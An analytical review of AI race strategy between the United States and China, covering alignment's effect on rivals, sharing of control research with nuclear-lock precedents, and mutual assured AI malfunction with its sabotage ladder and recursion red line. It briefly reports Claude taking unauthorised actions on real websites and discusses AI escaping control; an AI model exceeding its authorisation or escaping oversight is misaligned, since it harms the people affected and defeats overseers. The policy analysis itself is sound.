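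*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the view that the level of risk has little effect on whether competitors choose unsafe development. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The data did not support the preregistered hypothesis about differences between risk levels. The data and a model suggest that unsafe choices can arise from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. If governments behaved like this, they wouldn't take more risks when the technology became safer, and most of the safety gain would remain. But in the experiment the risk fell on the individual player, and a cabinet deciding whether to deploy a superintelligence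 may think harder about a 90 per cent risk than a volunteer playing a game.

The gap between the competitors also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard is most dangerous when it is hostile and capable enough to have a real chance of winning by cutting corners. It can compete with less risk if it catches up, and it may hold back if it is too far behind. An obedient AI that gave one state a clear but beatable lead could therefore make its rival build AI more recklessly. That might alarm the leading state too, since it would share in any disaster.

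### Would states rather race or hold back?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. It assumes that states care more about relative capability than absolute safety, because defeat by a rival seems immediate and misalignment seems remote. If alignment work slows progress, a state that pauses to do it becomes less secure, so competition pushes states to do as little alignment work as they can get away with.

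Katzke and Futerman think this is the wrong game. For the sake of argument, they accept racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival might go to war to stop the project. AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm every army would also be the hardest kind to control. And whoever controlled it could overturn the state's own political system, so even a successful American project might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

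If racing is that dangerous, each state would prefer to hold back as long as it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with a payoff of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could work even with imperfect verification.

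A state's payoff from racing alone depends partly on whether it expects to control the AI it builds. Suppose better alignment raised that payoff from 2 to 9 and left the others unchanged. A state would then need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before it was better off holding back itself. If the payoff rose above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman could reply that good control leaves the dangers of war and domestic tyranny in place, so the payoff would stay low. But a leader who would personally control the AI might not see the concentration of power as a drawback.

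Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state could decide to build a superintelligence. In it, the United States believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese superintelligence as equally bad whether or not China controls it. A government that cares only about national survival will accept a 10 per cent risk of losing control to avoid a 20 per cent risk of Chinese superintelligence. If better methods cut the risk of losing control to 1 per cent, it would build one even if it thought China had only a 2 per cent chance of doing so.

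Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation depends on telling a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI, which they think is possible because the project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. This is compatible with Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI in general, since outsiders might be able to tell that a state was building a superintelligence but not what the state would use it for. But the companies with the largest data centres also use them for commercial AI, which makes it harder even to identify a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could also make such projects harder to spot.

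### Whether China is racing

All these models assume that someone is racing, but Rendall and colleagues argue that it is far from clear that China is. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They add that much of the lobbying behind this story comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in policies that favour competition.

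They also doubt that Washington has consistently behaved as if it were in a race, because it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first superintelligence would determine the world's future would be unlikely to sell its rival the hardware to build one, though commercial pressure might explain the sales.

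This evidence is stronger on what China says than on what it plans, since a state that had decided to race might well keep quiet about it. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a rival would notice the construction and power use of a superintelligence project, the lack of any obvious Chinese project is some evidence that China isn't racing now, though it shows little about what China would do later. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if American leaders keep insisting that a race is under way, which is how a security dilemma would begin. For similar reasons, Mueller advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to oversell the military and coercive potential of its AI.

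### How better control could calm a race

If both governments want to avoid a race, controllable AI makes restraint easier. A government can keep a promise to stay out of a rival's power grid only if its AI agents obey it. The argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* would also be weaker if alignment slowed progress less, because it depends on that slowdown. Some alignment work, such as instruction-following training, makes a product more useful, so a state has no reason to skimp on it, whatever its rival does.

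Rendall and colleagues argue that states should share what they learn about controlling AI. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even research that one country does alone could make every country safer if it shared the results. Sharing would also signal that the country wanted to cooperate. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

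The precedent shows that bitter rivals can value each other's control over dangerous weapons. A permissive action link, like intent alignment, helps keep a weapon under its government's authority but does not limit what the government may order. The Soviet Union could accept that because it could retaliate against an American attack whether or not American warheads had locks. If superintelligence took away a rival's ability to retaliate, sharing a better alignment method would do much less to reassure it. A government might also hesitate to give an adversary such a method because it may make an AI more capable, whereas the lock did not make the warhead more powerful.

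In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain that might overcome this reluctance. The leading state shares some of its technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses something by breaking it. But when technological pre-eminence brings large rewards, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner would bring very large rewards, so better control could also make the bargain harder to strike.

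## Would a state rather face a rival's obedient AI or one the rival cannot control?

A government that fears its rival's AI may hope the AI won't work, but whether that hope makes sense depends on how the AI goes wrong.

The cyber command's agent could affect a hostile neighbour in three ways. It could fail, missing intruders and crashing halfway through operations, which would benefit the neighbour. It could escape its operators' control, spreading across networks at home and abroad and disabling whatever got in its way, which would harm the neighbour along with everyone else. Or it could work as intended and black out the neighbour's capital because its commanders told it to.

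Most governments would rather a hostile rival's AI failed than obeyed, but it is much less obvious that they should want it to escape the rival's control. Anyone who takes comfort in a rival's alignment problems may be imagining an AI that doesn't work, when the real risk is one that escapes. The rival's adversaries can't choose which they get. A tendency to ignore instructions might only spoil operations in this year's agent but make next year's more capable version impossible to stop. Even a simple malfunction can be dangerous, since a warning system that mistakes a weather rocket for a missile could start a war.

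### An illustration with numbers

Suppose the neighbour wants to estimate its expected loss, *L*, from the agent. Let *p* be the chance that the cyber command loses control of the agent, and *C* the cost of that to the neighbour. If the command keeps control, let *u* be the chance that it uses the agent to coerce the neighbour, and *D* the cost of that. Then:

*L* = *pC* + (1 − *p*)*uD*

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the figures here are illustrative. Let *C* be 100, *D* be 60 and *u* be 0.5. If *p* is 0.30, the neighbour expects to lose 30 from loss of control and 21 from coercion, or 51 in all. If better alignment cuts *p* to 0.05, the expected losses become 5 and 28.5, or 33.5 in all. The neighbour is better off, even though coercion is more likely because the agent is more likely to stay under command.

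But the command may also be more willing to use an agent it trusts. If *u* rises to 0.9, the neighbour's expected loss from coercion is 51.3 and its total expected loss is 56.3, which is higher than with the unreliable agent.

| | *p* | *u* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent | 0.30 | 0.50 | 51 |
| Reliable agent, same intentions | 0.05 | 0.50 | 33.5 |
| Reliable agent, break-even | 0.05 | 0.81 | 51 |
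| Reliable agent, more coercion | 0.05 | 0.90 | 56.3 |

So a hostile state's AI being obedient doesn't by itself make the neighbour worse off. In this example, its reliability would also have to make coercion about 60 per cent more likely. Alternatively, if alignment made the agent a better weapon and *D* rose above about 97, the neighbour would be worse off even if *u* stayed at 0.5.

The result is most sensitive to how bad an escape would be. If *C* is above 144 and the other figures are unchanged, the neighbour is better off facing the reliable agent even if the command is certain to use it. Anyone who thinks an escaped superintelligence would kill everybody should therefore want even an enemy's superintelligence to be controllable. Someone who expects engineers to be able to clean up after an escaped AI, as they would after a bad computer worm, could reasonably prefer that a rival's AI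 be uncontrollable rather than obedient. The incidents of 2026 look more like the second case, since Anthropic judged that Claude's unauthorised actions on real websites had done minimal harm. A state's preference may therefore reverse as AI improves. The thesis probably fits best when an AI is strong enough to be a good weapon but too weak to evade control for long.

A rival should find the first big improvement in control much more reassuring than later ones. Once *p* is down to 0.05, cutting it to 0.01 lowers the expected loss only from 33.5 to 30.7, and a rise in *u* from 0.50 to 0.55 would cancel that gain.

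The ratio *uD*/*C* plays roughly the same role as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. But the formula treats *u* as a fixed fact about the other government, when the neighbour can influence it by threatening to retaliate or offering a trade, or can wait for a change of leadership. None of this is likely to work on an escaped AI, which may have no territory to lose and no reason to bargain. This difference may be the best argument for preferring the obedient AI, and it is also why *C* may be harder to reduce than *D*.

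The argument weakens if the obedient AI could take away the neighbour's ability to retaliate, because the neighbour's threats would then do little to deter its rival. Even so, conquered peoples have often survived and regained their independence. A government with an obedient superintelligence might be much harder to overthrow than past empires were, but the chance of recovery is still a reason to consider domination less bad than extinction.

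### Locks for Soviet warheads

States have faced a similar choice over permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear warheads. Rendall and colleagues cite these locks as a precedent for sharing research on AI control. In the example's terms, a lock on a rival's warhead lowers *p* but does not restrain the rival's leaders.

The United States nevertheless shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without giving away sensitive information about their weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give this explanation in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), drawing on Jeffrey Ding's study of such transfers, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024).

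Washington wanted Soviet warheads to go off only on Moscow's orders, so it helped Moscow prevent unauthorised use. It was content to let ordinary failures continue, such as missiles missing their targets, and did not offer to fix them.

The distinction between helping a rival secure a weapon and helping it improve one is harder to maintain with AI, because a state that shared a better alignment method would both help its rival keep control of its AI and make that AI more reliable at carrying out the rival's orders.

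### When China asked for the same help

China's experience was different. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives a participant's account in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. In 1982 Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with permissive action links. American energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

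China seems to have needed the help. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China designed its warheads mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, the assurance that a weapon will produce no significant nuclear yield if its explosive goes off by accident at any single point. The Americans thought Russia might by then have helped China with locks.

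That year Washington approved exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories. The Chinese scientists were particularly interested in making weapons safer, but the State Department initially confined the programme to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. Most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to Pakistan's and North Korea's weapons programmes.

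Caution was reasonable, as Hecker's visit to China's weapons academy in October 1994 shows. His hosts told him they wanted to carry out a few more nuclear tests to improve safety, and the academy carried out a test that same week without his knowledge. According to a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, that test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads that would later let China put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate an explosive that is much less likely to go off by accident. The test series therefore made China's warheads both safer and more threatening, and the visiting Americans could not have separated the safety improvements from the added threat.

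The exchanges ended in 1999, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed with the committee that China had obtained classified information by spying, and said this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. But the panel also said that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for safety and for command and control.

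Attempts to revive the programme in the mid-2000s failed because China wanted a letter from the United States stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept only "legal".

Hecker still believes cooperation was the right course. Work with China's civilian institutes continued, and before the 2008 Olympics it improved physical security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. China's weapons scientists also went on working with their Russian counterparts, mostly on weapons-related science rather than security. By ending the exchanges, the two governments cut off one of Washington's few sources of information about the Chinese programme without isolating China.

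Hecker helped build the programme, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Some of his evidence also supports the sceptics. He argues that China was less interested in specific American secrets than in learning how American laboratories did science, because that knowledge would last. If so, friendly visits may have strengthened China's weapons programme even where nobody gave away a secret. He also points out that American scientists worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China, with about 45 nuclear tests to America's 1,054, had more to learn. Safety help may therefore carry the least risk for a state when its rival is already its equal. A country that leads in AI would be closer to America's position with China.

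Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement between the two countries on nuclear security, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, although experts from both sides met near Beijing in July 2026. At talks in China in October 2025, NTI promoted "fail-safe" reviews, in which a nuclear-armed state looks for ways someone might use its weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. Because each state can review its own arsenal, states can learn from one another's experience without seeing one another's designs.

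### What rivals could share about AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues examine which kinds of AI safety research rivals could do together. They worry that joint work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose secrets about other technologies, or let a partner plant a hidden flaw. They judge that research on verification and shared protocols carries less risk of these harms than work on evaluations or infrastructure.

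Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. A method for checking that figure probably wouldn't help anyone build a better model. But inspectors in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a partner that helped design the checking software might leave a back door so it could cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

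Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules about whom to tell. They mostly contain what both sides already know, so they reveal little. Rivals could even agree on standards for protecting a model's weights from theft while keeping their own security arrangements secret.

Evaluations are riskier because a good test of a dangerous ability also gives developers a target. If the cyber command shared its test of whether an agent could break into a power grid, a rival could use the test to measure its own progress towards building such an agent. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance from a model, and these methods can become improvements. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", a simple instruction that greatly improved results on many tasks. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing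 cluster for safety research, could also serve other purposes.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It accepts the lesson of the nuclear locks, that the United States may want to make its competitors safer for its own sake, but suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and concentrate on risk management protocols and incident reporting. It also concludes from the locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The American and Chinese weapons laboratories lost that contact in 1999 and never fully restored it.

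Bucknall and colleagues compare four fields, none of which is the training that makes an AI obey. They do mention one such training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a safety technique that also improves performance. The work that rivals can most easily share therefore reduces the chance of losing control only indirectly, while the methods that would reduce it most may also strengthen the rival. AI has no obvious equivalent of the early nuclear lock, which was simple, separate from the weapon's design and immediately useful.

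Research on systems that monitor an AI and step in when it misbehaves may come closest to making AI safer without making it a better weapon. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly evaluate such systems without the risks of evaluating the models themselves. But a government with a good monitor could give its AI agents more freedom, so even this research could make an obedient AI more useful as a weapon.

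Governments may have limited control over whether AI safety research reaches their rivals. Researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, and publish much of what they find. A government that wanted its rival's AI to remain unreliable would have to restrict its own scientists, which might slow its own progress on controlling AI.

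### What Washington and Beijing say

The two governments have repeatedly endorsed human control. In November 2024, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues record.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China to "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the agreement covers existing systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no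 major breakthroughs. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

An incident channel would be most useful when a state cannot tell an accident from an attack. If the cyber command's agent shut down a foreign port without orders, the command could call to say so and help to stop it. But better control over the agent gives the other government less reason to believe the call, because accidents become rarer and any harm is more likely to have been ordered. Using the figures in the earlier example, and assuming that accidents and attacks look alike at first, a neighbour harmed by the unreliable agent should put the chance of an accident at 46 per cent. If the agent is reliable and the command's intentions are the same,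 the chance is only about 10 per cent. The command would need to offer evidence, such as the agent's logs, because its word alone would persuade few people.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed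 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

These statements are consistent with states preferring rivals that control their AI, but they are weak evidence of that preference because states give up little by making them. They also don't specify what the humans in control may order.

A strict version of the Shenzhen understanding could still offer a rival some protection. If a person had to examine and approve every major military action, a government that trusted its AI could not remove those checks, so it would gain less speed from the AI's obedience. But a person who approved whatever the AI proposed would satisfy the wording without slowing anything down, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from careful review.

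Bessent's remarks show that a state can agree with its rival that humans should control AI and still fear the rival's AI. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks.

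## How does mutual assured AI malfunction treat a superintelligence that its state controls?

A state that fears its rival's AI could use sabotage to try to stop the rival from building it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which making an AI obey its government does little to protect that government from sabotage.

### Two reasons to sabotage one project

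Suppose state A is building a superintelligence. If A loses control of it, A's rival, state B, may be destroyed along with A. If A keeps control, it could develop new weapons much faster than B can.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage that such weapons might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", A could, for example, use a cyberweapon to wreck B's infrastructure, but B could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", A could also prevent that retaliation, perhaps by tracking B's submarines and mobile launchers or shooting down its missiles. Other writers call this a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals and stay ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that either advantage would put B's survival at risk, so B will try to disable the project before A finishes it.

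People have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got their weapons. Iran is a better precedent for sabotage, since the Stuxnet computer worm damaged its nuclear facilities, but Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation as China could.

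Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, note that even A's allies would have reason for grave concern about a project that might escape control. Those allies have much less to fear from a superintelligence that A controls. Proof that A's AI obeyed it would therefore reassure them more than it would reassure B, and B might find fewer countries willing to tolerate its sabotage of the project.

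### Sabotage before the fact

Mutual assured destruction deters a nuclear attack because the attacked state could still retaliate and destroy the attacker. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies instead on preemption, with state B sabotaging state A's project before A has a superintelligence to use. B therefore doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike, and it can act anonymously because the sabotage works even if A doesn't know who did it.

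Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

- spying on the project
- covert interference with the AI's training
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI

B would start with the mildest steps on the escalation ladder, which would warn A and give it time to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want states to agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes sabotage of an AI project for the start of a general war.

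MAIM also requires states to leave their AI projects exposed to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that states won't fortify data centres, and would build the centres far from cities in case someone attacks them. They doubt that fortification would work, partly because a large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

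"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes letting rivals inspect each other's data centres, perhaps with AI inspectors that examine the code on site and report only whether the facility is creating new destabilising models. This could spare data centres that serve ordinary customers from sabotage. But a superintelligence project would presumably fail the inspection even if its builders fully controlled it, because the inspectors would be looking for dangerous capability.

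Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect this standoff to last forever. They hope it will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably.

### Intelligence recursion as the red line

B still has to decide when A has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at *intelligence recursion*, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would nominally match the output of a million researchers, although they would compete for computing power and duplicate some of one another's work. Even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year, so a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability.

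Recursion is an attractive red line because it could be dangerous whether or not the state keeps control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state attempting it at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control, and that a state that kept control might gain a strategic monopoly.

Better alignment would make starting a recursion more tempting. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that, without coordination, a state will decide whether to start one based on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues would like a similar standard for AI, but worry that officials afraid of falling behind would accept a risk above 10 per cent.

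### How close developers are to the line

The best public evidence on how far AI has taken over AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

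METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

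This is not yet intelligence recursion, because Hendrycks and colleagues exclude research in which AI only assists people. But people could gradually hand over the remaining work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. One year's acceleration at one company is weak evidence for that date, but it makes recursion a practical concern for governments now.

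Even people with inside information did not find it simple to decide when Anthropic had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

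A company can reasonably use a forecast to decide when to take more precautions. But if B used the same standard to decide when to sabotage A, it might attack to prevent a recursion that would never have happened.

### Why a state might hide its progress on control

The earlier formula for a neighbour's expected loss, *L* = *pC* + (1 − *p*)*uD*, can show what A gains by proving that its AI is under control.

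In the strict version of MAIM, B expects to be destroyed or subjugated whether A's AI escapes or A uses it against B, so B's losses from an escape (*C*) and from hostile use (*D*) are both 100. B also doesn't trust A's intentions at all, so it puts the chance of hostile use (*u*) at 1. B's expected loss is then 100 however good A's control is, so alignment is irrelevant to B and A gains nothing by proving its control.

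Most governments would probably be less certain about a rival's intentions. The table shows, again with illustrative figures, what happens if A cuts its risk of losing control (*p*) from 30 to 5 per cent.

| B's view of A's intentions | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|
| A is certain to use its AI against B | 100 | 100 |
| A has a 50% chance of doing so | 65 | 52.5 |
| The chance rises from 50% to 70% because A trusts its AI more | 65 | 71.5 |

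Proof of control makes sabotage less attractive to B in the second row but more attractive in the third. The effect reverses when the chance of hostile use rises above about 63 per cent.

As long as A fears losing control of its AI, it has its own reason to hold back, and B can wait. If A announces that it has solved the control problem, B learns that A may soon start a recursion and that B has little time left to stop it. A may therefore do better to keep a breakthrough in control secret until B can no longer interfere.

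This is a deduction from MAIM's premises, but there are hints that people might reason this way. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests several reasons why China might not attack American AI projects. One is that Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could control and use an advanced AI built by an American company, and proof of control would remove that reason for restraint.

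RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a policy exercise about what the United States should do if China were first to build AI of roughly human-level generality. Participants who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China tended to recommend action against China's AI progress. Those participants may already have been more hawkish, so the exercise cannot show that reducing the fear of an accident makes people more aggressive. But it does suggest that people who worry less about AI itself can still see a rival's progress as a reason to act.

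Secrecy could also backfire. If A hides its progress on control, B may sabotage the project because it fears an accident, and A's allies may sympathise with B. Hiding makes sense only if B fears what A would do on purpose more than it fears an accident. Once B understands A's incentive to hide its progress, it has less reason to believe A's claims that its AI is still too unreliable to use.

### A 25 per cent chance

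In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney identifies three premises behind the prediction that MAIM will restrain a superpower. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage.

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60 per cent).
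3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The figures are Delaney's personal judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. Even if MAIM were established, it might not last, since a country could try to build a superintelligence in secret.

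Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. He notes that an American superintelligence could do this to China whether it was obedient or had escaped control. The first premise therefore doesn't depend much on whether American alignment research succeeds.

The case for the second premise is that China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty once nothing forced the United States to do so. But China would also fear escalation, and might hope to keep up by copying or stealing American models. Delaney adds that the United States could not tell whether one of China's long-range missiles carried a nuclear warhead, which would make a conventional strike on a data centre extremely dangerous. Even with a decisive advantage, the United States might not conquer China, because doing so could still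 bring it more harm than benefit.

Better control seems likely to weaken the third premise most. Delaney thinks that the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that a president who backed down could present the decision as a response to America's own safety worries. If researchers had shown that they could control the AI, the president would lose that excuse, and the United States would be giving up a more valuable project. Better control could therefore make China more willing to attack and Washington less willing to yield, which would make a crisis more dangerous than the 25 per cent figure suggests.

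Alignment also affects whether MAIM would be worth having. Delaney points out that if researchers can't solve alignment without a long pause, forcing the United States to slow down might be worth some risk of war. If they have already solved it, they no longer need a delay to prevent a loss of control. The remaining benefit is that no country dominates the others, and people will disagree about how much risk of war that justifies.

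### Whether anyone would believe the threat

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was among the first detailed criticisms of MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates its objection that the threat isn't credible, because neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

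Hendrycks and Khoja reply that B wouldn't need to hit everything. The most advanced AI depends on a few very large data centres and a fragile chip supply chain, and most laboratories have poor security. This answer is reasonable for now, but Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors could make sabotage harder by improving their security or spreading training across more sites.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that nuclear deterrence has seven features that MAIM lacks or may lack:

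- a clear red line
- attacks that the victim can see coming
- attackers that the victim can identify
- forces that survive a first strike
- retaliation that almost certainly succeeds
- weapons that are hard to lose control of
- a shared understanding of how deterrence works

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test for a policy of preemption, because B can disable a project without surviving a first strike or identifying an attacker. That removes some items from the list, but B still has to worry about how A will respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

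Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. They point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation. But if that threat protects the grid, it may also protect American data centres from China. The example is good evidence that vague threats can deter, and it is also some evidence that other countries might not dare to carry out MAIM.

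Rehman and colleagues object that A loses its project whether it stops because of B's threat or B sabotages it, so A might as well carry on and hope to finish before B acts. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat could still be useful because it would make A spend money on protection and might steer it away from recursion toward slower, less dangerous methods. If A ignored every warning and fortified its project, B would have strong evidence that A was hostile.

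The last part of this reply is weak because a peaceful state that feared sabotage would also want to protect its data centres. B could mistake that fear for ambition, as in any security dilemma.

### What a rival can see

B also needs to know how close A is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that both superpowers are likely to misjudge each other's progress. B may start a war over a threat that doesn't exist, or it may miss a real one and give A the chance to become unbeatable.

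Arnold identifies four difficulties in monitoring a rival's AI progress. First, chips and data centres are the easiest to track, but new algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Second, progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report. Third, many laboratories do the work, often at several sites. Fourth, spying on a project to judge the danger looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so the monitoring could itself cause a crisis. A would also have good reason to spread false information to make its progress look slower than it was.

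Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but say it applies to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They see MAIM as a way to get states to accept inspections, because a state that refuses them risks sabotage. They reject David Abecassis's objection that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for B to react, and say most forecasts allow months or years.

Abandoning mutual assured AI malfunction wouldn't give states a clearer view of each other's AI projects, but a policy of sabotaging suspicious projects makes each misjudgment more dangerous. Rehman and colleagues, whom Mazarr quotes, warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

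METR's experience at Anthropic supports Arnold's argument. Its staff had the company's cooperation and weeks of access to internal data, but still could not say confidently whether the pace of progress had barely increased or nearly tripled. Anthropic then had METR redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A government would be even more reluctant to let a hostile state publish or keep such evidence.

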